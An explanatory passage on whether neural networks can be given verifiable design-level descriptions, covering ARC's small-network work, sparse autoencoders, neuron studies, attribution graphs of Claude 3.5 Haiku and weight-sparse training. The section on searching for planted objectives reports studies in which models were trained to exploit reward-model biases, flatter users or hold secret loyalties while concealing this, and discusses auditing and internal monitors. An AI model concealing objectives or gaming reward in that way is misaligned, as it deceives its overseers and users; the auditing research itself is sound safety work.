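For the list 3, 5, the nodes hold 2 and 0. The first node is active, so the second number is larger and the second largest is in position one. The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly off, so it can give the wrong answer when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, worked out a simple formula for the output in each, and calculated from the weights alone that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 lists. The failure rate in tests was almost exactly the same.

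ARC also measures, in bits, how much luck a description leaves unexplained. A fact that had an even chance of being false adds one bit. For this network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, size comparisons in four regions for 4, and a near-perfect match in the other two regions for about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly as much as training had to select for, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

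The next network has 32 parameters, handles lists of three and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC thinks it more or less understands this one. The third has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time, but ARC has not managed to explain it. Going through the regions one by one no longer works, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps.

ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 hidden nodes do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Two others use the largest number with one item left out, which helps because removing the overall largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. Most of the other 11 nodes have too many connections to separate in this way. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 nodes,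 and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's nodes to them. The hand-built network is a good design for the task but doesn't describe the trained network, much like documents that describe a program as it should have been.

How hard a network is to describe completely depends on more than its number of parameters. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied have 19 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network, but they compute one weighted average and contain no ReLUs. The smaller network applies a layer of ReLUs ten times. ARC also sets a stricter standard, since it wants to calculate a network's accuracy from its structure at least as precisely as random tests could with the same amount of computation.

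### Conditions on hidden nodes

A description can shorten a proof even if people can't interpret its terms. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for patterns of active and inactive nodes that guarantee a particular output. In the toy network that returns its input, for example, an active first node and an inactive second node guarantee a positive output.

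An engineer can use such a pattern to split a proof into two steps. To prove that every input between 0.5 and 1 gives a positive output, the engineer shows that all these inputs produce the pattern, and then that every input producing the pattern gives a positive output. This is the refinement argument with a statement about hidden nodes as the intermediate step. In a prototype ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers, a suitable pattern in the third hidden layer would leave at most 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes for each step, instead of 2³⁰⁰ for the whole proof.

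Gopinath and colleagues applied their technique to ACAS Xu and to a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and used the patterns to simplify proofs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a successor tool that also uses the nodes' values. It can be used to check parts of a network separately and to monitor the network in operation.

These conditions are precise, and a verifier can check them, but they are more like the intermediate steps of a proof than a design. Each one covers only the inputs that produce its pattern, and a reviewer cannot compare a list of active nodes with a requirement such as "identify pedestrians".

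### Estimating behaviour without a readable description

ARC has also stopped trying to produce descriptions that people can read. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes formal-language explanations that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate a quantity, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

Suppose an alarm classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysis of the network's structure establishes that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. About 3 million tests would be enough to measure the three separate probabilities, whereas seeing the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸ tests. This would avoid the 3/n limit on black-box testing. The calculation depends on the conditions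 being independent. Engineers once assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, but Knight and Leveson's experiment disproved this. ARC wants to derive independence from the network's structure instead of assuming it.

So far the method works for networks with random weights. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* announced an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output without running it. It tracks the mean and spread of the nodes' values, and how they vary together, from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also sometimes estimate the probability of events 100 times too rare for a similar amount of testing to detect, with an error under 30%. The guarantee in the accompanying paper, *Estimating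 the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), is an average over random weights for very wide networks, so it doesn't apply to any particular network.

Deeper networks are harder. The first phase of a public contest that ARC sponsored used networks 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods were mostly variations on random testing. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closed in October 2026. A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry found that calculation beats testing up to a depth of about 24 layers when each layer has 64 nodes, and to more than 48 layers when each has 1,024.

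This algorithm ignores the dependencies that training creates between nodes, which a description of a trained network has to capture. ARC plans to record these dependencies as they form. An ARC researcher admitted in June 2026 that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. The researcher also argues for watching training because recovering a description from the finished weights alone could be hopeless. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, in practice, no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and weights might be scrambled in the same way.

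If ARC succeeds, engineers will get a failure rate, which conventional design documents can't provide. But they will still lack a design to help them locate a fault or limit what they recheck after a change.

### Programs as descriptions, and networks with known answers

A program would be a more convenient description, because engineers already know how to review one. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues automatically turned small trained networks into programs, using ideas from mechanistic interpretability. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies a similar approach to attention, the part of a transformer that weights the items in its input.

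Researchers cannot easily tell whether a recovered program is the right one when nobody knows how the network works inside. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test a recovery method on a network whose algorithm they already know. The paper compares the usual practice to inventing a microscope without ever being able to point it at a familiar object.

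Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to generate many pairs of programs and weights, then trained a second network to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly. More than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals, which is enough to meet a requirement about outputs. The rest may look just as plausible, and a reader can tell they are wrong only by checking them against the known originals.

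Thurnherr and Riesen attribute their success partly to the unusual simplicity of compiled weights. *InterpBench* (2024) offers a more realistic test, with 85 transformers trained by gradient descent to follow the same internal steps as compiled ones. It also includes a network trained on a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable on ordinary ones. Success is weaker evidence of reliability, because these networks were trained to implement a neat algorithm and ordinary networks may not contain one.

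### Do trained networks have separable parts?

Filan and colleagues looked for parts in a network by dividing its nodes into clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), they report that trained networks often divide more cleanly than networks with random weights, and that adjusting the training can make the clusters clearer with little loss of accuracy. A follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tested what the clusters do and found some evidence that they specialise.

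Strong connections inside a cluster don't show that the cluster has its own function. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás and colleagues argue that grouping whole nodes may not be enough, and look at individual weights instead. If a network can both add and multiply, their method freezes the weights and searches for the smallest set that can still add. The researcher then removes that set and keeps the other weights, to test whether only addition needs it. If the two functions are separate, the network should still multiply but no longer add. If it can do neither, the functions share weights, and an engineer can't change one without rechecking the other. *Break It Down* (Lepori et al., 2023) also examines function, and presents its results as evidence that networks can solve a task by combining parts that handle separate steps.

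These experiments use different definitions of a part, so a network can meet one definition but not another. The definition based on function is more useful for verification, but even then the parts need to be nearly independent. A cluster with fewer outside connections than expected by chance could still interact with all the others.

Small networks differ in how well they divide into separate parts. In modular addition networks, the nodes divide cleanly by frequency, and Wu and colleagues could sort the nodes of their networks into independent circuits. An engineer can check such groups one at a time, but they differ from the modules in a programmer's design because each group does the whole calculation in its own way and the network adds up the results. In ARC's 432-parameter network, five nodes form a fairly isolated group, but most of the others don't belong to one.

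### How the cost grows with size

| Network | Is the description faithful? | Is it complete? | Do the parts have meanings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second largest of two (10 parameters) | Yes, with a known error rate | Yes | Yes |
| Largest of four (8,300 parameters) | Proved for 95% of lists | Except for small patternless errors | Yes |
| Addition on a 59-hour clock | Within a loose limit | Nearly, for the middle layer | Yes |
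| Shuffles of five objects | Proved for at least 95% of pairs, in 45% of networks | Nearly, in those networks | Yes, to a mathematician |
| Second largest of ten (432 parameters) | Roughly, with no limit on the error | No, 5 of 16 nodes | For those five |
| ACAS Xu, with conditions on nodes | Yes, where a condition applies | No | No |

Only the 10-parameter network has a description that clearly meets every criterion. Most of the others are so small that engineers could test them on every input and wouldn't need a description.

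Descriptions would matter more for larger tasks, where exhaustive testing is impossible. If the lists in Gross and colleagues' experiment had eight numbers instead of four, there would be 16.8 million times as many to try. The computation needed for the proof that checks only simpler lists grows with the square of the length, so it would only quadruple. Gross and colleagues also tried their method on 604 other networks, with lists of various lengths. As with the five-part program, a good division into parts keeps the number of cases from growing too fast.

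That is only the computation needed to run the proof once somebody has found the description. Gross and colleagues started with a task whose algorithm fits into a sentence, and ARC has put substantial effort into explaining a network with 432 parameters without finishing. ARC hopes eventually to automate the search, so that finding an explanation takes about as much computation as training the network. In *Returning to ARC*, a post from August 2026, ARC's executive director calls this a bold hypothesis and gives it less than even odds.

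## How close does interpretability come in large language models?

A language model with 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, but it has almost 20 million times as many parameters as the network that ARC couldn't finish explaining. Nobody has a complete description of such a model, but researchers have partial descriptions that contain some of what the missing documents would. Some describe what single units do, and others trace how units combine to produce an answer. Researchers also search models for behaviour that their makers never asked for.

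### What counts as a unit?

For years, most researchers thought the single neuron was the wrong unit to study, even though it was the obvious one. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons may store each concept as a pattern across several neurons, so that no single neuron has a clear meaning. Suppose a layer holds only two values but has to represent three concepts, and each concept adds its own pattern to those values:

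| Concept | Added to the first value | Added to the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| Hebrew | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| DNA sequences | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a researcher multiplies the two values by the matching values in that concept's pattern, adds the products, and treats a negative result as zero. A legal text in English gives the values 1 and 0. The result is 1 for legal language and −0.5 for the other two concepts, which count as zero. Two values can therefore represent three concepts if the concepts rarely occur together. A legal text in Hebrew gives the values 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts measure 0.5, half their true strength.

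A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such patterns from a model's internal values. Its first half turns the values x into a long list of strengths, one for each pattern, or "feature". Its second half multiplies each pattern by its strength and adds them up, which gives an estimate x̂ of the original values. Training minimises:

loss = (distance between x and x̂)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

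The first term penalises errors in the estimate, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong. Anthropic used this method to divide one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

The estimate is never exact. For the legal text in Hebrew, adding the two patterns at half strength gives 0.25 and 0.43, only half of each true value. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a researcher puts an autoencoder's estimates back into one layer of a language model, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that it is hard to convert prediction quality into computing power accurately, and researchers have improved their methods since. But an unintended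 function could be in whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

The features are also not a fixed list of parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between autoencoders of different sizes and found that the smaller autoencoders' sets of features were incomplete. They then trained autoencoders on the patterns that another autoencoder had learned. Features from a large autoencoder were often not the smallest parts but combinations of features from a smaller one, as a feature for Napoleon might combine "French", "general" and "emperor".

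*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a related method. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature responded only in some contexts, and those contexts became narrower as the researchers allowed more features. A specific feature can also take over some of the cases a general one would cover, so a feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. A reviewer who saw that feature labelled "US cities" would draw false conclusions about New York.

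Leask and colleagues still think autoencoders can be useful if researchers choose a size that suits their task. This approach is also reasonable for requirements about outputs, because they need only one faithful description. The missing information is a bigger obstacle than the choice between lists.

### The case for single neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and used them to trace how models produce answers.

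Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata now argues that researchers misread that evidence. In InceptionV1, an old image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense to people. Researchers have since changed how they structure deep networks to help them learn better. When a model of the same size is trained on the same data with those changes, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

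Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two half-neurons. Roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Much of the apparent muddle came from how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The final combination looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps.

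These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Qwen model more formally. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind could.

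*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons do instead of what makes them fire. It describes a neuron that responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

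Neurons have a clear advantage over learned features as the units of a design level. They are already in the network, so two engineers who examine the same model start with the same list. The engineers also don't have to reconstruct anything or use a translation map that could do the computation itself, as the flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments did.

The list is very long, however. Tigges and colleagues found that they could set the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations to zero at every step and raise the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons that had to stay. In Google's Gemma 3 family, their share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. In the model that Tigges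 and colleagues had tested, the share that had to stay under their rule was about 18%, rather than 7.8%, once inneratom-ai included a group of neurons they had left untouched.

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had one clear function, a reviewer would have far too many statements to check against a requirement, and a different selection for every token. The neuron results are good evidence that unit descriptions are possible for most of a large model, but they don't supply the level above, a description of how the units combine.

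### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders and neuron studies both describe a model's values as it runs. Parameter decomposition divides the weights, which stay the same for every input. Suppose part of a network takes two numbers, a and b, and returns:

(2a + b, a + 2b)

A researcher can split its weights into two pieces whose outputs add up to the original:

- Piece 1 returns (1.5(a + b), 1.5(a + b)).
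- Piece 2 returns (0.5(a − b), −0.5(a − b)).

If a and b are equal, piece 2 returns zeros, and the researcher can delete it without changing the answer. If b is the negative of a, the same is true of piece 1. If the network receives only these two kinds of input, each piece handles one kind, although the network uses all four original weights for both. In a real model, a computer searches for pieces that add up to the original weights, with only a few that matter for any one input.

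Dividing a network's weights into pieces would help an engineer who has to switch off an unwanted function in a purchased network, as EASA's rules may require, because the engineer can remove the weights that make up a piece. Together, the pieces account for all the network's weights. The claim that a piece doesn't matter for certain inputs is uncertain, because researchers can usually test it only on a sample.

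Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reports that VPD, a recent version of the method, found fewer active pieces in the ordinary neuron layers of a language model than there are neurons. If those layers used superposition heavily, one would expect more. Linsefors still expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream, the shared list of values that a transformer's layers use to pass information to one another. The residual stream is the nearest thing a transformer has to an interface between modules, so engineers might understand every unit and still be unsure what the units send each other. More encouragingly, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would at least give the interface a stable format.

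### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues recover attribution graphs, each something like an architecture document for one prompt. One example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95.

The researchers begin by building a replacement model. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process it. The replacement model keeps the attention but replaces the neuron layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is similar to an autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and each of its features can contribute to every later layer. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token.

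The replacement is far from perfect. For Haiku, the transcoder's average error was 21.7% by the researchers' normalised measure. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest ones don't raise the score.)

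To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed at its original pattern and add a correction at each layer to make up the difference. The corrected model exactly matches Haiku's output on that prompt, but only because the correction forces it to.

They then draw a graph in which a box is an active feature and an arrow is its direct effect on a later one:

strength of arrow = activity of the first feature × weight connecting it to the second

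A feature with an activity of 4 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the feature its arrow points to. All the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The corrections also have boxes, with arrows out but none in, because nobody knows where the missing values come from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This usually cuts the number of boxes to about a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers label the rest and group similar features by hand.

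For 36 + 59, the simplified graph has two main kinds of path:

| Path | What it takes from the prompt | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Size | The rough size of each number | The sum is about 92 |

The paths combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. People learn a different method at school, where they work out the last digit and carry a one.

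The graph describes the corrected replacement, and Haiku itself might work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues change features in Haiku and check whether the effects match the graph. They reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6. The features for "6 + 9" and "ends in 5" weakened, the size path was mostly unaffected, and Haiku output 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed features for rough size instead, the last-digit path was unaffected. The two paths are therefore fairly separate, and an engineer could study them one at a time.

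By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path the change would disrupt, but not the exact result. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are coarse, because the tests change whole groups of features at layers chosen for the strongest effect.

Their broader measurements support the same conclusion. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An engineer needs a limit on this growth to add up tolerances, and the researchers don't have one.

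The unexplained part is also larger for some prompts than for others. In one example, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and random capitals. Almost all the boxes for the scrambled words were corrections, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text, and this prompt was unusual. Attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose, so a safety engineer would most want the description to work in cases like this.

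### Why an account of one prompt is not a specification

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a graph of Haiku answering a medical question. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea, and asks which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggests visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. The graph shows that Haiku reached this suggestion through that diagnosis rather than by simply matching words. When researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis, a problem with the bile system.

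This is good evidence about that patient, but a requirement would cover all patients. Even if the graph is completely correct, Haiku could ignore the right diagnosis in a woman who described her headache in different words. In the notation of the refinement argument, C ⊆ D has to hold for every input, and an attribution graph describes C for only one.

An engineer also can't simply apply the same graph to nearby prompts. Ameisen and colleagues liken their corrected replacement to an approximation that is exact at one point and gets worse further away. For instance, the straight line y = 6x − 9 touches the curve y = x² at x = 3, where both give 9. At x = 4 the line gives 15 instead of 16, and at x = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. Someone who knew only the line couldn't tell how far from x = 3 it stays accurate.

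Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also doesn't explain why attention moves particular information. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed the first "Aunt". When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose B because B was the correct option, but not how it determined that 1945 was correct. Attention would move different information for a different prompt, and the graph gives no rule for predicting which.

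A graph also shows only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. When Haiku invents facts about someone it doesn't know, something may have wrongly suppressed these features. The suppressed features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

Ameisen and colleagues came closer to a general description for addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which problems activate each feature. For prompts in this format, the record is a complete account of when each feature is active, as a unit design would be. They also used it to find mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary texts. For example, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it meant "a 6 and a 9 are being added". They point out that such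 mistakes must be harder to avoid in vaguer areas, such as the many grades of refusal. Outside arithmetic, they found most of the permanent connections between features difficult to understand, partly because features that are never active together can still have strong connections.

Automation makes it practical to cover more prompts. Earlier studies had found by hand that models asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first represent Texas and then Austin. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically traces, groups and labels such steps for a whole set of questions about capitals. A description that fits every question in the set may still fail on one outside it. The clock-face description of modular addition supported a claim about every input because researchers could calculate a limit on its error from the weights, and no comparable calculation exists for these graphs.

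### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can look for an unintended function without describing the whole model. They test such searches by planting a function in a model and asking others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, is the best-known test of this kind.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, summarises an experiment by Marks and colleagues. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Reward models have biases that lead them to give some answers high scores for bad reasons. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit these biases wherever it could and not to reveal this objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model, using behavioural tests, interpretability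 tools and analysis of its training data.

Three of the four teams found the objective, including some of the specific biases. Their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. In V-model terms, the training data belong with the requirements, and the successful teams learned a good deal from reading the data. The experiment shows that outsiders can discover a hidden objective, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so from the weights alone.

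One model and four teams are also too few to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) retrained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents about it, and all were then trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

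| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the agent starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Adding a pattern for "honesty" to the model's internal values | 22.3% |

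The three best tools all treat the model as a black box. A helper model writes many varied inputs, and the agent reads the responses. Tools that use internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

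Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. Some tools gave accurate clues in separate tests, but the agent often didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the useful results, or failed to turn a clue into the right guess. The agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better with the same information. The results therefore reflect both the tools and the agent, and don't show that the information is missing from the weights.

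Neurons may be more useful for this than autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This works when the auditor has a copy of the model from before the behaviour was added. It is less helpful for a function that was there from the start, since there is no earlier version without it to compare with.

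They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A black-box test would have shown that the models now answered the test questions incorrectly, and an engineer might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The internal evidence corrected this false safety claim, and it did not need to be complete to do so.

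### What a successful or failed search proves

An auditor who suspects a hidden objective can test for it by predicting how the model will behave in new situations. If the predictions come true, the model has an unintended function, however the auditor came to suspect it. One confirmed case disproves a claim that the model has no unintended functions, but it doesn't rule out others, and finding the first may even make a second more likely.

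A failed search is worth as much as the search's chance of succeeding. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find one 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that an objective is there is:

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

So the audit cuts the risk by about half, which is useful but much less than an assessor would need for a dangerous system. Even this figure overstates the audit's value, because the agent's ten guesses per run would include many false alarms.

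Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent, because the same tool tends to miss the same things. The chance that ten independent runs would all miss an objective is 0.42¹⁰, or about 1 in 6,000. With ordinary chat, the agent in *AuditBench* found one behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs and another, excessive deference to users, in only 17. With the automated tester's summaries, it found them in 37 and 41 runs. Using different tools is therefore better than using one tool repeatedly, although all of them might miss some behaviours.

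The 58% is also an average over behaviours that researchers planted. The same tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned these behaviours from documents, but helped little with models that had learned them from conversations, especially after stronger training against confession. Nobody knows how an objective that arose accidentally in ordinary training would compare, so an engineer has no reliable figure to put into the formula. An auditor of a language model also can't fall back on tracing each part of it to a requirement, as a reviewer of ordinary software can with each line of code.

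### The dispute over assurance

Cammarata thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than researchers had feared. If a network's neurons and circuits are already understandable, researchers can study them directly, and AI agents can run the experiments on a very large scale. The agents in Tigges and colleagues' work already write descriptions and test them. Using agents answers the important objection that people could never explain billions of parameters by hand, which ARC's experience with 432 parameters suggested.

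Two leading teams have moved away from trying to describe whole networks. Smith, Nanda and six others explain in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later.

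Neither team considers interpretability useless for safety. Lindsey argues that it is becoming more necessary, because developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that inspects internal values might catch what the text leaves out. Its job would be similar to that of the program that compares the two networks in the runway-sign reader. It could support a safety argument by catching some failures during operation, and its makers could measure how often it works even if they didn't understand the rest of the model.

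Google DeepMind's 2025 report discusses two ways to argue that a model is safe even if its objectives might be wrong. A developer can show that the model isn't capable of causing harm, or that safeguards would stop it from doing so. The developer can make either argument without recovering the model's design, although evidence from inside the model might strengthen it. Both arguments become harder to make as models grow more capable.

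Recent evidence about units favours the optimists, but the two teams make the stronger case about what interpretability can contribute to assurance now. Labels for individual neurons are an advance since 2023, but a safety argument needs statements about how neurons combine, with error bounds that hold for untested inputs. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure in a labelling study. Even if the figure holds up, researchers will still have to group the hundreds of thousands of neurons that a large model uses for each token into few enough parts for a reviewer to check.

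## Can a network be trained to follow a design written beforehand?

Ordinary training scores only a network's outputs, so it doesn't encourage the inner parts to have jobs that anyone could describe. Some researchers have changed the training to give the network a structure they chose. The methods range from limiting the number of connections to prescribing each intermediate step of a calculation.

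### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with mostly zero weights. They specified how many connections the network could have, but not what any part should do. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each block and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many others.

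The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quoted text with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

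Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another, with two. The model gives each opening bracket a value, averages this over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model is right both times. In a nested list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so the model writes one closing bracket when it should write two.

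Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then confirmed it in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Reviewers work the same way when they compare a design with the requirements (D ⊆ R), so the recovered circuit served one of the main purposes of a design level.

The evidence that the network matches the circuit (C ⊆ D) is weaker. The network can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and it fails when the circuit is removed, but both tests use only examples of that task. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An engineer would have to find out what the other 32 do. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing.

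Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and researchers have had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest doing this for narrow but important behaviour such as deception, though their results are preliminary.

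*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation of what it does on one kind of text may not apply to other kinds.

### Choosing where a network learns

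A developer may want everything a model learns about cyberattacks to end up in one group of neurons, so that it can be deleted later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) presents a way to arrange this. In its simplest form, it adds one factor to the usual training rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × slope of the loss

For a text labelled as about cyberattacks, the mask is 1 for weights in the chosen group and 0 for all others, so the text changes only that group. For other texts, the mask can be 1 everywhere. The developer chooses which weights learn from certain data, which provides a kind of traceability from training examples to weights. Training still determines how the group works.

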